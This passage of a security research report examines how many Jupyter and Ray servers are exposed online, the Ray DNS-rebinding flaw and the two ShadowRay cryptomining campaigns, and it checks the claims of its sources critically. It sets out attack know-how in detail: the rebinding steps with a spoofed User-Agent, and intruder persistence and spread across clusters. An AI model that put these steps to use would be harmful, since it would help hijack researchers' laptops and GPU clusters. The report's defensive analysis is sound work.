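| November 2024 | Aqua Security, using Shodan | About 15,000 Jupyter | About 150 (1%) |
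| April 2025 | Hou and colleagues, using FOFA | 24,531 Jupyter Notebook | None confirmed in a sample of 379 |

For the servers in the last row, Hou and colleagues sent requests without a login to 379 of the 24,531, and 53 (14%) responded, but only to a request for the server's version number. All 13 kinds of request for kernels and sessions failed, as did all 6 kinds for files. If those requests would have worked on an open server, finding none in 379 puts the open share below about 0.8% with 95% confidence, or fewer than 200 servers. Applying the 14% rate to all 24,531 servers gives about 3,400, but this is an estimate of how many would reveal their version number, not of how many notebooks are open.

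The number of servers a search finds depends heavily on the search terms. In 2022, Aqua searched for JupyterLab and found just over 70 servers, most of them with no login and already infected with malware. Karl and colleagues had found 1,369 the year before, nearly all of them protected. The number of JupyterLab servers is unlikely to have fallen that far in ten months, so Aqua probably searched for text that appears mainly on servers that don't require a login.

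Based on these counts, probably at most a few hundred Jupyter servers are open at any one time. More must be open at some point during a year, because servers come and go. Karl and colleagues rechecked the 4,221 open servers of all types in their study every three hours for four weeks. At the end, more than half were still open, 43% had gone offline or behind a firewall, and only 3% had stayed online and gained a login. Notebooks stayed open much longer than tools for automatically building and testing software.

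There is less data for 2026. LeakIX wrote in February that Jupyter notebooks "still routinely run without a password", but gave no number. In August, Bitsight's *Project Jupyter Jupyterlab Global Footprint* listed 61 observations of JupyterLab in its industry table, but not how many required a login.

### Exposed Ray servers

The Ray counts vary far more. In March 2024 Oligo Security wrote of thousands of exposed servers, but it told TechTarget that it had observed around 500 exposed addresses. Censys' *March 28, 2024* (2024) counted 315 hosts in the same week. Some of the gap probably comes from counting different things. A cluster normally has one dashboard but may contain hundreds of machines, and Oligo's post switches between servers, clusters and companies.

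Censys also reported that 77% of its 315 hosts showed a login page. Ray had no login page at the time, so these hosts either had a separate login in front of the dashboard or were not ordinary Ray dashboards. The other 70 or so might have been open.

In November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz reported "over 200,000" exposed Ray servers in one passage and "more than 230,000" in another, citing Shodan. They compared this with the few thousand Oligo saw in 2024, but in a map caption they described the growth as tenfold, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. They also say that some of the servers are honeypots and that "a portion" are confirmed as vulnerable or compromised, but they don't say how large that portion is.

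Most of these were probably not working clusters, because the Ray count is larger than Censys' total for a whole group of popular AI tools. *State of the Internet 2026 Preview* (Censys, 2026) reports that about 183,000 addresses exposed at least one of 43 AI tools in October 2025. The preview doesn't list all 43, so Ray may not be among them, but the total does appear to include Ollama, which was by far the most common tool in Hou and colleagues' data.

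Duplicates and decoys could account for much of the Shodan figure of 230,000. Hou and colleagues found 6,206 records under a single domain name that came from just two addresses. In 2021 Karl and colleagues found 3 million addresses that seemed to have every port open, and those they checked ran none of the expected applications. The publicity around ShadowRay also gave researchers a reason to set up decoys that look like Ray. The Shodan figure therefore counts records that looked like Ray, and the number of real clusters without a login is probably much smaller, though this evidence doesn't establish by how much.

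Daily Security Review's *ShadowRay 2.0 Botnet Campaign Exploits Ray Clusters for Cryptomining* also gives a figure of more than 5,000 Ray nodes, but describes them first as publicly accessible and elsewhere as being infected by the malware. It gives no source for the number. It also says that Ray fixed the flaw in version 2.4.0, although Ray had no login until version 2.52, so its figure deserves little weight.

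Press reports have also confused exposed servers with compromised ones. SecurityWeek's *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign* correctly describes the 230,000 servers as accessible from the web, but its next sentence says that many servers belonging to startups and research organisations "have been compromised in this campaign". Lumelsky and Elbaz had written only that many of the exposed servers belonged to such groups. They did find compromised clusters, some very large, but their post does not support a claim that intruders took over 230,000 servers.

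More recent counts cover AI tools in general. In 2026, Censys found more than 294,000 addresses exposing one of the 43 AI tools it covered, and Sabin (2026) reports in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* that this number grew 63% in nine months. Censys highlights the fast growth of Langflow and LiteLLM, two tools for building AI applications, but its preview gives no separate figure for Ray or Jupyter. The closest thing to an independent count of Ray in 2025 comes from Hou and colleagues, who found 365 servers running Ray Serve. Ray Serve is Ray's library for serving models to users, so this count does not cover the dashboard.

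### What scans miss

Scans also undercount exposed servers. An IPv4 scan misses servers that have only an IPv6 address, the newer type, and a scan of 12 ports misses a notebook that its owner moved to another port. A cluster that was open for one afternoon may never appear. Internet scans also can't detect servers that are open only to a university or company network.

A Jupyter login page doesn't show whether the machine behind it has GPUs, so nobody can say how many exposed servers belong to GPU clusters. It also doesn't show whether the token is secret or posted in a public forum. A server's address often reveals only which company rents out the machine. Karl and colleagues found that about 64% of the open servers were on hosting providers' networks. They could not identify the owners themselves, so they had to send the large cloud companies lists of affected addresses.

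The most reliable way to test whether a server is open is to run something on it, which researchers avoid for legal and ethical reasons. Karl and colleagues instead inferred that a server was open from the pages it returned. The attackers whom Lumelsky and Elbaz tracked sent Ray dashboards small jobs that made each vulnerable machine contact them, so they may well have had a better count than any researcher.

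## Can a web page reach a Ray server that listens only on a laptop?

Before Ray 2.52.0, a malicious web page open in Firefox or Safari could submit a job to a Ray dashboard that listens only on 127.0.0.1, and so run commands on the laptop. An internet scan can't find such a dashboard, but the laptop's browser can reach it and runs scripts from websites the owner visits.

This flaw is CVE-2025-62593. According to the public advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), the malicious script could also arrive in an advertisement. The advisory credits Avi Lumelsky of Oligo Security with the idea for getting past Ray's check for browsers, and Jonathan Leitschuh, then at the security company Socket, with building the full attack and reporting it.

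### The same-origin policy

Browsers keep websites apart with a rule called the same-origin policy. An origin is the combination of a protocol (such as HTTP), a host name and a port. A script can read responses from its own origin, but normally not from any other. This is why a news site can't read the webmail that its visitor has open in another tab.

The policy is less strict about sending requests. A script may send simple ones to other origins but can't see the replies. Before sending a less usual request, such as one with altered headers (the labelled lines of information sent with every web request), the browser checks whether the other server allows it. A page from an attacker's site and a dashboard at localhost:8265 have different origins, so the policy should restrict the page's access to the dashboard.

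But the policy compares host names, not numeric addresses. The browser looks up each name's address in DNS, the internet's directory of names, and the name's owner controls which address DNS returns.

### DNS rebinding

An attacker can exploit that control by changing the address while a page is open:

1. The attacker registers a name, runs the DNS server that answers for it, and sets up a web server on port 8265, the same port as the Ray dashboard.
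2. The victim's browser looks up the name, receives the address of the attacker's web server, and loads a page containing a script.
3. The attacker changes the DNS answer to 127.0.0.1, the victim's own machine.
4. The script sends another request to the same name. The browser looks the name up again, connects to 127.0.0.1, and reaches Ray.
5. The protocol, name and port are all unchanged, so the browser treats Ray as part of the attacker's site. The script can now send requests to Ray and read the replies.

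The attacker has to use port 8265 in the first step because the port is part of the origin, and DNS can change only the address.

Jackson, Barth and colleagues wrote in 2009 that researchers had known of basic versions of DNS rebinding since 1996, and that attackers could use it to get around firewalls and copy documents from company networks. Browsers defend against it by caching DNS answers for a while, but GitHub's *DNS rebinding attacks explained* calls this defence far from perfect. Some routers and company networks also discard outside DNS answers that point to private addresses.

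Leitschuh used an existing tool that automates the rebinding. He warned that it might take several attempts, but he got it to work on a Mac on several home networks around Seattle.

### Ray's check for browsers

Ray's developers had anticipated attacks from web pages. Common browsers all identify themselves with a User-Agent header that begins with "Mozilla". The dashboard rejected requests with such a header if they tried to change something, for example by submitting a job. Ray's command-line tool and Python library identify themselves differently, so the check did not affect them.

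After rebinding, a script in Firefox or Safari could get past the check by changing its User-Agent, and then submit a job. Both browsers follow the Fetch specification, which sets out how scripts make web requests and allows a script to choose its own User-Agent. The advisory notes that Chrome was safe because of a bug that stops scripts from changing the header. A comment in Ray's code had called the check "very weak, but hard for a browser to bypass", on the mistaken assumption that a script in a web page could not alter the User-Agent.

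To submit a job, a web page had to both use rebinding and change the header. Saglam points out that without rebinding, the same-origin policy still applied even if the page changed the header. Rebinding alone may have been enough to read from the dashboard, even in Chrome, because the dashboard is a web page that Ray had to let browsers load. Leitschuh's script fetched the dashboard's front page first to confirm that it had found Ray.

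Ray 2.52.0 came out on 21 November 2025 and the advisory followed on 26 November, though Saglam dates both to 26 November. Saglam writes that the release replaced the old check with "proper browser-origin controls". *Ray Dashboard CSRF Fix*, a summary of the code change, says the release began testing for headers whose names start with Sec-Fetch, which browsers add to describe where a request came from. Only the browser can set these headers, and a post on the developer blog macarthur.me recommends headers of this kind as more trustworthy than others.

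This test probably had a gap. Browsers send Sec-Fetch headers only to addresses they class as trustworthy, meaning encrypted sites and localhost (http.dev, *Sec-Fetch-Mode*). A rebinding page normally uses an unencrypted connection under the attacker's own domain name, so its requests probably lack these headers. Version 2.52.1, released by 8 December, tests for more browser headers. The release notes, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Build* (2025), describe this as "more robust handling" of the same flaw but don't indicate whether the attack still worked against 2.52.0.

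The check also missed requests that delete something, although it covered those that create or replace something, so a web page could still delete jobs or shut down Ray Serve. GCVE's *GHSA-Q5FH-2HC8-F6RQ* (2026) describes this flaw, CVE-2026-27482, which Ray's developers fixed in version 2.54.0 in February 2026. The flaw did not let anyone run code, but it shows that this kind of defence depends on the developers recognising every browser and covering every type of request.

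### Why a token stops the attack

Ray's optional token, which arrived in the same release as the fix, protects the server even when rebinding succeeds. A user pastes the token into the dashboard once, and the browser keeps it as a cookie for up to 30 days. The rebinding script's requests reach Ray, but browsers store cookies by host name, and these requests use the attacker's host name, so the browser does not attach the cookie saved for localhost. GitHub describes the same limit on rebinding attacks in general.

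The script has no other way to get the token. Ray's command-line tool reads it from a file in the user's home directory, which a web page cannot open, and the token is too long to guess. The request therefore arrives without a token, and Ray rejects it. The same check would have stopped a web page from deleting jobs, since that attack also worked only on dashboards that didn't require a token.

Saglam recommends the token partly because it works whether or not the browser has its own protection. Some browsers now restrict requests from public websites to private addresses, a feature called Local Network Access. APNIC's *State of DNS rebinding in 2023* (2023) explains that the feature blocks a script's request when the target is "less public" than the page. It also reports that testers could still use rebinding in Chrome to reach a home router through the router's public address. The Ray advisory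 says the newer browser restrictions may help, but notes that browser makers rolled back an earlier attempt.

### Jupyter's check of the host name

Jupyter has two protections against the same attack. Since 2016, it has generated a token by default, which works here for the same reason as Ray's. It also checks the host name to prevent DNS rebinding, according to its configuration documentation.

Every web request has a Host header containing the name the browser used to reach the server, and a script cannot change it. When a researcher opens a notebook normally, that name is localhost or 127.0.0.1. After rebinding, it is still the attacker's name, because the attack only works if the name stays the same. Jupyter rejects the request if the name isn't a local one. This check is simpler than Ray's because it doesn't involve detecting whether a browser sent the request.

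By default, Jupyter checks the host name only when the server listens solely on the loopback address. A server that listens on all interfaces may have many legitimate names, so Jupyter skips the check and relies on the token.

That matters for people who run Jupyter in a container, such as the doctoral student in the earlier example. The notebook listened on all interfaces, which turned off the host name check, and its token was blank. The student's browser could reach the notebook through the SSH tunnel, so a page using DNS rebinding could in principle have run code in it before anyone opened the firewall.

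### What is known about real attacks

CISA added CVE-2025-62593 to its catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities on 17 August 2026. Federal civilian agencies had until 20 August to patch Ray or stop running it, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*. University of Georgia's *CISA Tells US Agencies to Fix Security Bugs* reported that CISA introduced deadlines this short in June, in response to AI models that speed up finding and exploiting flaws.

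Little is public about the attacks behind the listing. CISA adds a flaw to the catalogue only when it has evidence of exploitation, but it doesn't usually publish that evidence. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) repeats CISA's statement and explains the browser attack, but names no victim or attacker. Saglam calls the listing accurate but doesn't describe an incident.

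In its note of 28 November 2025 in MITRE's *CVE-2025-62593*, CISA at first recorded only a proof of concept (a demonstration that the attack works) and said that attackers could not automate the attack. On 11 March 2026, VulnCheck listed the flaw as exploited, five months before CISA did, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025).

The most detailed public evidence comes from *RondoDox Botnet*, a report by João Godinho of the security company Bitsight. It describes a network of hijacked devices whose operators tried 174 different exploits on Bitsight's honeypots between May 2025 and February 2026. They often sent many unrelated exploits to the same machine in the hope that one would work. An exploit that Godinho identifies as CVE-2025-62593 first appeared on 24 November 2025, two days before the advisory. Godinho attributes the timing to a demonstration that was already public.

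The RondoDox operators' request had a User-Agent beginning with "Mozilla", which the old versions of Ray rejected, so Godinho concludes that the exploit could not have worked. In early January 2026 the operators cut the number of vulnerabilities they were using from around 40 to two, neither of them in Ray.

These attempts also differed from the attack in the advisory. RondoDox connected to the honeypots directly over the internet, not through a victim's browser. An attacker who can connect directly can submit a job without rebinding. Honeypots like these could not have recorded the browser attack, because the malicious request passes between two programs on the victim's own laptop.

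OSV's *CVE-2025-62593* cites Godinho's report, so the report may have contributed to the decisions to list the flaw as exploited. CISA may also have private evidence of attacks through browsers. Public sources document a working demonstration of the laptop attack and a botnet's failed attempts on exposed servers, but no case of someone losing control of a laptop this way.

The advisory gives the flaw 9.4 out of 10, but Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62593* rates it "Important" instead of "Critical" because a victim has to visit a malicious page and the rebinding has to succeed. The victim also has to be running an old version of Ray at the time and using Firefox or Safari. Red Hat's rating seems the better guide to how often the attack would work, while the advisory's higher score reflects how much an attacker could do afterwards.

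### From the laptop to the cluster

A laptop often holds what an intruder needs to get into a GPU cluster, even though it may have no GPU worth stealing. In Ray's guide to tokens, researchers launch a cluster from their own machine, using a configuration file that names the cloud provider, region and machine types. Ray needs access to the researcher's cloud account to rent those machines and an SSH key to log in to them. A command submitted to Ray on the laptop runs under the researcher's user account, so it could read the configuration file and probably the keys and cloud credentials.

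It could also read the cluster's token, which Ray stores unencrypted in the researcher's home directory and which doesn't expire. Suppose a researcher's current project uses a recent version of Ray with a token, but an older project on the same laptop still uses version 2.40. If the researcher starts the old version and visits a malicious page, the intruder could copy the newer cluster's token. The intruder would still need a network route to the cluster, which the SSH key might provide.

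According to the advisory, rebinding can also reach Ray servers elsewhere on a private network. The attacker points the name at the head node's private address instead of 127.0.0.1, and the browser connects from inside the office network or over a VPN, an encrypted link into it. This works only if the attacker knows or guesses the address and the dashboard listens on it. The attacker could then use the laptop's browser to submit a job to a cluster that has no connection to the public internet.

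SSH port forwarding, which Ray's developers recommend, creates a similar opening. While the forwarding is active, a page that rebinds its name to 127.0.0.1 would reach the cluster's Jobs API through the laptop, and its command would run on the cluster. This is inferred from how forwarding works, not from a reported attack. A researcher who upgraded Ray only on the laptop would still be vulnerable, because the cluster's copy of Ray handles the request.

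## What did intruders do in the first ShadowRay campaign?

The intruders in the first ShadowRay campaign sent jobs directly to Ray dashboards that were open to the internet, so they did not need a victim's browser. They then opened reverse shells and installed cryptocurrency miners. Oligo Security described the attacks on 26 March 2024, and nearly all the public evidence comes from Oligo.

### How Oligo could see the attacks

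The Ray dashboard lists the jobs submitted to the cluster, including the command each one ran. Anyone who can open the dashboard can also fetch a job's printed output. On a cluster without a login, an intruder could therefore read the owner's jobs and those of earlier intruders. Avi Lumelsky, a researcher at Oligo, says in Help Net Security's *AI framework vulnerability is being used to compromise enterprise servers (CVE-2023-48022)* (2024) that traces in the Jobs API showed "exactly how the attackers did what they did".

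The dashboard's history covers only commands that went through the Jobs API, so commands an intruder typed in a reverse shell left no entry. An owner who deleted a cluster and built a new one also started with an empty history. Oligo's evidence is therefore better for how intruders got in than for what they did afterwards.

Some of Oligo's screenshots go beyond job history and show running processes and open connections to mining services. Oligo doesn't explain how it captured these. It helped several affected companies close their clusters, so some of the images may have come from those companies.

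### The dates

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2023 | Bishop Fox tells Anyscale about the missing login | Bishop Fox's advisory |
| 5 September 2023 | An intruder opens a reverse shell on a Ray cluster | Job history that Oligo read |
| 16 November 2023 | Protect AI discloses other Ray flaws and publishes an attack module for the Jobs API | Bishop Fox's advisory |
| 28 November 2023 | The CVE entry for the missing login appears | The entry's own date |
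| 21 February 2024 | An intruder installs the earliest miner that Oligo noticed | Oligo's report, without further detail |
| 26 March 2024 | Oligo publishes its findings | News coverage that week |

Oligo gives two reasons for dating the first attack to 5 September. In the main text, it cites public records showing that the address linked to the first miner had accepted connections on the targeted port since that day. But an open port shows only that strangers could connect, and Oligo writes that the breach "might have started" then. The better evidence is a reverse shell run on 5 September, which Oligo describes in an image caption as the oldest it had seen on a Ray cluster.

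That was eight days after Bishop Fox sent its private report to Anyscale. Nothing suggests that the report leaked, and an attacker could have noticed from the Ray developers' published instructions that no step in submitting a job involved a login. Oligo told TechTarget that it did not consider ShadowRay a zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit before the developers know about it.

Oligo describes attacks lasting "at least 7 months", a figure that comes from the oldest case and is rounded up slightly from six months and three weeks. Oligo reports little about the five and a half months between the first reverse shell and the first miner, so its evidence doesn't show seven months of mining.

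### From an open port to a miner

Oligo doesn't publish a complete history for any one cluster, so the order of the stages is partly a reconstruction. The intruders first had to find open dashboards. The case study in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, begins with a scan of public addresses. This is a reasonable inference, but Oligo doesn't report seeing any scans, and a job history wouldn't show them because it starts with the first job. The case study also incorrectly states that Ray's dashboard listens on all network interfaces by default.

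The intruders then tested whether a cluster would run their code. Oligo found a job containing a short Python program encoded in base64, which makes text unreadable at a glance but is easy to reverse. The program made the machine look up a domain name belonging to Interactsh, a free service for security testing. As soon as this happened, Interactsh notified the intruders and gave them the machine's address.

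This method suited the intruders because they didn't have to run a server that investigators could trace. Computers also look up domain names all the time, so one more lookup attracts little attention. Legitimate testers use Interactsh this way too, so a job like this does not by itself prove that a criminal sent it.

Intruders also submitted jobs that printed the file where Linux stores password hashes, and the job history shows that this worked several times. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and an attacker who has one must guess passwords until one produces the same hash. Linux normally lets only the root account read this file, so the jobs that worked were probably running as root. Root access may have been more useful to the intruders than the hashes, since people usually log in to rented machines with SSH keys rather than passwords.

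The machines also held several private SSH keys. One set of credentials on AWS gave access to every machine in its cluster. Oligo shows that intruders could have taken these keys, but not that they did.

Next, the intruders opened reverse shells. They used a standard Python module to make the shells behave like ordinary terminals, and at least once they routed the connection through a tunnel. Oligo found shells that were still active. A reverse shell lets an intruder look around and react without submitting a new job each time. Blocking incoming traffic to port 8265 doesn't necessarily cut off a shell that is already open, because the shell uses an outgoing connection.

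On one machine, the intruders downloaded a publicly available script meant to give them root access. Oligo checked the script on VirusTotal, a site that runs files through many antivirus programs, and none of the 59 programs flagged it. Oligo writes that the intruders "tried" to gain root this way but doesn't say whether they succeeded.

The mining programs included XMRig, NBMiner and a Java miner for the cryptocurrency Zephyr. Some copies of XMRig ran only in memory, leaving no file on disk for a scanner to find. The intruders probably used both CPUs and GPUs, since Zephyr's mining method favours CPUs and NBMiner is made for GPUs.

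### The secrets on the machines

Oligo found many passwords, keys and tokens on the compromised clusters, some of them in the environment variables of the Ray process itself.

| What Oligo found | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|
| Passwords for production databases | Download whole databases and, on some machines, alter or encrypt them |
| Private SSH keys | Log in to other machines in the cluster, or to machines built from the same template |
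| Access to AWS, Google Cloud, Azure and Lambda Labs accounts | Reach customer data, source code and more secrets |
| Administrator access to Kubernetes | Infect other programs on the same Kubernetes cluster and read their secrets |
| OpenAI tokens | Use up the company's OpenAI credit |
| Hugging Face tokens | Open private repositories on this model-sharing site and replace the models there |
| Stripe tokens | Drain the company's payment account |
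| Slack tokens | Read the company's messages and post new ones |

The right-hand column lists what the intruders could have done. Oligo has evidence that they read password hashes, but it presents no record of anyone using a token or downloading a database. Lumelsky told Help Net Security that nobody could know exactly what the attackers had done with the secrets. The Record's *Thousands of companies using Ray framework exposed to cyberattacks, researchers say* goes beyond this evidence in reporting that the hackers "leaked a trove of sensitive information".

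Still, an intruder with root access and a working shell could have copied any of these secrets in seconds without leaving a trace in the job history, so the owners would have been wise to treat them all as stolen. Oligo reported the OpenAI tokens it found through OpenAI's bug bounty programme. It also warned that intruders could have stolen or altered the production models running on some clusters.

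### The victims

Oligo does not name any victims. It lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the affected sectors, and also mentions medical companies, video analytics companies and elite educational institutions. Oligo names Uber, Amazon and OpenAI only as companies that use Ray, according to Anyscale, and does not say that intruders compromised any of them.

According to Audacy's *Hackers may have breached ‘very well-known, large organizations’ through Slack and OpenAI*, Oligo's researchers told Forbes that the victims included at least three household names and dozens of smaller organisations. The three largest may each have had thousands of compromised machines, though the wording could also mean thousands between them. The intruders came in through Ray, not through Slack and OpenAI as Audacy's headline suggests. Slack and OpenAI tokens were among the things they could have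 taken.

The total number of victims is unclear. Oligo's report refers to thousands of compromised servers in one place and hundreds of compromised clusters in another, which would be consistent if a typical cluster had around ten machines. But Lumelsky told Help Net Security that Oligo had seen hundreds of compromised clusters in three weeks, each with one public address, and that most contained "hundreds to thousands of servers". If only half of 200 such clusters had 200 machines each, those alone would total 20,000 machines.

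Even the number of clusters may be too high, because Censys found only 315 Ray hosts that week, and most of them had a login page. Oligo may have counted clusters that had since gone offline. The evidence suggests that the campaign reached dozens to hundreds of clusters, but it isn't enough to give a firm number of machines.

Oligo believes the intruders "are probably part of a well-established hacking group", because of the scale of the attacks and the similar patterns it saw on many clusters. This is weak evidence that one group was responsible. The intruders used free tools that anyone can download, and any attacker who finds an open dashboard can get in. Oligo also refers to mining "campaigns" in the plural. A mining account that appeared on many clusters would be better evidence, but Oligo doesn't report how many clusters shared one.

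### What the campaign was worth

Oligo estimated that the machines and computing power that "might have been compromised" were worth almost a billion US dollars, but it did not publish the calculation. The only price it gave was for renting one GPU machine from AWS, which could cost up to $858,480 a year at the time, or $98 an hour. At that price, a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 machines for a year.

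The price is a maximum, and many of the machines must have been cheaper. One of Oligo's screenshots shows a machine with A6000 cards, which are much less powerful than the GPUs in the most expensive AWS machines. At $10 an hour, it would take about 11,400 machines to reach a billion dollars in a year. That number is possible given Lumelsky's description of the clusters, but nobody has published a count to confirm it.

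The estimate also covers a whole year, but Oligo published its report 34 days after the first miner it noticed. Even if intruders had controlled 1,165 of the most expensive machines for all 34 days, the rent would have been about $93 million. The owners would have paid much of this anyway, because they were already renting the machines. Their extra costs would have come from slower jobs, added machines and the clean-up.

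Other writers have dropped Oligo's qualifications. The Record describes the sum as the total value of compromised machines and computing power, without the "might have been". *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, a MITRE post by Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024), describes it as the "user cost to pay for hijacked machines and compute time", which presents an estimate of what some machines might be worth as an amount the victims paid. No source gives a figure for the victims' losses.

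There is also little evidence of how much the intruders earned. Miners usually join a pool, a service that combines the work of many computers and shares out the rewards. The command that starts a miner normally contains the pool's address and the user's account name, so Oligo could look up one of the intruders' accounts in the pool's public ranking. It ranked 148th out of 3,216, in the top 5%.

This rank covers one account in one pool, and Oligo lists addresses at five mining services. Many of the other members may have been hobbyists with a single computer, so a place in the top 5% does not necessarily mean a large income. An account with tens of thousands of servers would probably have ranked well above 148th, so the intruders either spread their mining over many accounts or used far fewer machines than Lumelsky's description suggests.

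### Anyscale's response

Anyscale stood by its 2023 view that the missing login was not a vulnerability. On 28 March 2024 a spokesperson told Help Net Security that a Ray cluster in its default configuration, or set up according to the documentation, was not affected. The spokesperson also said that no users or customers had reported malicious activity, but many owners may not have known that anyone had broken in. Oligo praised Anyscale's security team for responding quickly and cooperating fully.

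Anyscale responded on 27 March by releasing a free tool for checking open ports. The tool did not add a login to Ray, although TechTarget called it an authentication tool. According to Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*, the owner copies a script to the head node and runs it. The script gets the list of ports Ray is using and can send it to a server that Anyscale runs. That server tries to connect to each port at the address the list came from, and the script then reports whether any port was open.

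Anyscale acknowledged that the tool can miss an exposed cluster if the network forwards a different outside port to Ray. It can also raise a false alarm, because it doesn't check whether Ray is the program behind an open port or whether that program requires a login. The tool doesn't look for miners or reverse shells either, so an owner could close the ports, get a clean result and still have an intruder on the machine.

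Anyscale planned to include the check in Ray 2.11, due in April 2024. It said it might record the addresses and open ports that people sent, partly to learn how common the problem was. This data could have helped settle how many clusters were exposed, but it would have covered only those whose owners ran the tool.

### MITRE's record

In December 2024 MITRE added the campaign to ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, as C0045. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* (2024) lists ten techniques, including stealing password hashes, hiding code and hijacking computing power. Its only source is Oligo's report, so it does not independently confirm the findings.

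The ten techniques MITRE lists include modifying a shell's configuration files so that commands run each time someone opens a terminal. This looks like a mistake, because the only evidence MITRE gives is that intruders ran commands in shells, and Oligo doesn't describe any changes to those files.

The entry also repeats Oligo's claim that this was the first known case of attackers exploiting vulnerabilities in AI infrastructure to reach AI workloads. Whether that is true depends on what counts as AI infrastructure. Aqua Security had found infected JupyterLab servers in 2022, though their owners were not necessarily using them for AI.

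MITRE lists the campaign as last seen in March 2024, but that is just the month Oligo published its report. Oligo wrote then that some clusters were still vulnerable, and Lumelsky and Elbaz reported a new campaign against Ray in November 2025.

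## How did later attacks on Ray spread, hide and get traced?

In late 2026, intruders were still getting into Ray clusters the same way as in the first ShadowRay campaign, by sending a job to a server that required no login. Their actions once inside had changed. In ShadowRay 2.0, a campaign Oligo Security reported in November 2025, they used Ray's scheduler to run scripts on every machine in a cluster, then used those machines to look for more clusters. Another group, which Elastic Security Labs observed in October 2026, altered the software that reports how busy a GPU is. Oligo later attributed ShadowRay 2.0 to a criminal group called TeamPCP. It has good evidence that the group attacked Ray clusters, but weaker evidence that the group ran the whole campaign.

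Lumelsky and Elbaz found ShadowRay 2.0 in early November 2025 and published their report on 18 November, three days before Ray gained a login. They had returned to Ray after noticing that some of Oligo's customers used it, though the campaign did not affect those customers. As in 2024, they could read the job history of compromised clusters. They could also follow changes to the intruders' scripts, which were kept in a public repository on GitLab, a site that stores code and records every change to it.

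They write that the campaign "could have been active since September 2024", but they don't explain the date. The earliest related attack on Ray that they have since dated took place on 26 July 2025.

### A job for every node

The intruders found open dashboards by submitting small jobs that contacted Interactsh, a free testing service also used in the first campaign. Further jobs identified the machine and the account they ran under. One script labelled a machine with eight processors and root access a "VERY GOOD BOY". Some scripts checked whether the machine was rented from AWS or had at least four processors, a minimum the intruders later raised to eight.

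Some of the early jobs failed because they lacked the necessary permissions. The intruders could read the error messages in the jobs' output and correct the next attempt. Lumelsky and Elbaz saw later versions of those jobs succeed.

A command sent through the Jobs API normally starts on the head node and leaves the rest of the cluster untouched. In an ordinary break-in, an intruder needs a password, a key or another flaw to get from the first machine to the next, a step that security researchers call lateral movement and that can take days. On a Ray cluster, the intruders could do without these because Ray itself distributes work across the machines.

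Ray lets a programmer pin a task to a particular node, for example when only that node stores a certain dataset. The intruders' Python script requested a list of all running nodes and submitted one task pinned to each. Every task downloaded another script from the GitLab repository and ran it. Without pinning, Ray's scheduler would have chosen the nodes and might have put several tasks on one machine and none on another.

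The intruders needed no password or SSH key for the worker nodes, because those nodes already accepted work from the scheduler. Even a worker with no public address, reachable only from the head node, would have run the script as long as it could connect out to GitLab.

The largest cluster that Lumelsky and Elbaz describe had more than a thousand active nodes. They estimate that renting it would cost over $3 million a year, and elsewhere they value the compromised clusters at $4 million a year. Like Oligo's billion-dollar estimate in 2024, these figures are hardware prices, not reported losses.

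### How one cluster led to another

The intruders also used compromised clusters to find new ones. Lumelsky and Elbaz describe a cycle:

1. A compromised cluster sends a test job to other Ray dashboards on the internet.
2. If a dashboard accepts the job, the machine behind it contacts Interactsh, which notifies the intruders.
3. The intruders send their full set of scripts to the new cluster.
4. The new cluster begins to send out test jobs of its own.

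ShadowRay 2.0 resembled a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help, because the intruders used each new victim to help find the next. But in this description, the result of each test goes back to the intruders, who then launch the full attack. The campaign would have spread like a worm if they had automated that step, but doing it by hand would have limited its speed to how fast a person could work.

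Lumelsky and Elbaz believe the campaign was automated, partly because the intruders replaced a blocked GitHub account within two hours. That is weak evidence, since a person can open an account in a few minutes. They also report "exponential growth" but give no count of infected clusters over time, and the 230,000 exposed servers they cite include decoys. The evidence fits "worm-like", a term they use in one passage, better than "self-propagating", the term used in their title and much of the news coverage.

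No matter who sent the full scripts, spreading the search over many victims made it harder to block, because the probes came from many companies' rented machines instead of one address. Blocking them is especially hard if some of those companies are the defender's customers or partners. A compromised cluster could in principle also probe dashboards on its own private network, although Lumelsky and Elbaz describe only attacks on exposed ones.

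### Updates every fifteen minutes

On each compromised machine, the intruders scheduled a task that downloaded and ran a script from GitLab every 15 minutes, so a miner the owner had deleted could soon be running again. They also installed fake system services and added commands to a file that Linux runs whenever someone opens a terminal. After trying several user accounts, they added their own SSH key to the keys accepted by the root account. That key would have kept working after the owner closed the dashboard, as long as the machine still accepted SSH connections from outside.

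The timer let the intruders change the software on all these machines by editing one file. Lumelsky and Elbaz compared the files from 2 and 4 November and saw changes in how the script recognised its own miner. Another script checked whether the victim was in China and, if so, used download servers that work there.

Using a public repository made the campaign easy to update, but it also let the hosting company interrupt it. Oligo reported the repository to GitLab, which removed it on 5 November. The intruders had a new one on GitHub by 10 November. GitHub blocked that account on 17 November, and the intruders opened a replacement the same day. The campaign was still active when Oligo published its report. A comment in one script contained the name of an older GitLab account, which GitLab had already blocked.

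Each removal cut off updates to machines whose timers pointed to the old repository. It didn't stop miners already running, and it left the dashboards open, so the intruders could resubmit the same jobs with a new download address. Lumelsky and Elbaz discovered the GitHub repository when its address appeared in one such job on a compromised cluster.

Lumelsky and Elbaz call the second phase "even more successful" than the first. Their main evidence is that the intruders' account reached first place in a new mining pool, but the pool had just over 100 registered miners, so ranking first may not have required much computing power. Records from the first phase's pool showed regular payouts, but they don't give the amounts. How much money these attacks make is no clearer than it was in 2024.

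### Did a language model write the scripts?

Lumelsky and Elbaz say that the campaign used "AI to attack AI", meaning that the intruders probably wrote their scripts with a language model. They base this mostly on the scripts' style. The code contained explanatory notes and pointless messages, which are strange to leave in a program meant to stay hidden. One comment, "Suppress the warnings inside payload as well", sounds like an instruction somebody had given to a chatbot. (A payload is the part of an attack that does the intruder's work.) The version on GitHub had a long list of changes with words in capitals. The intruders had earlier removed all the comments in a single edit, and Lumelsky and Elbaz suspect that a language model did that too.

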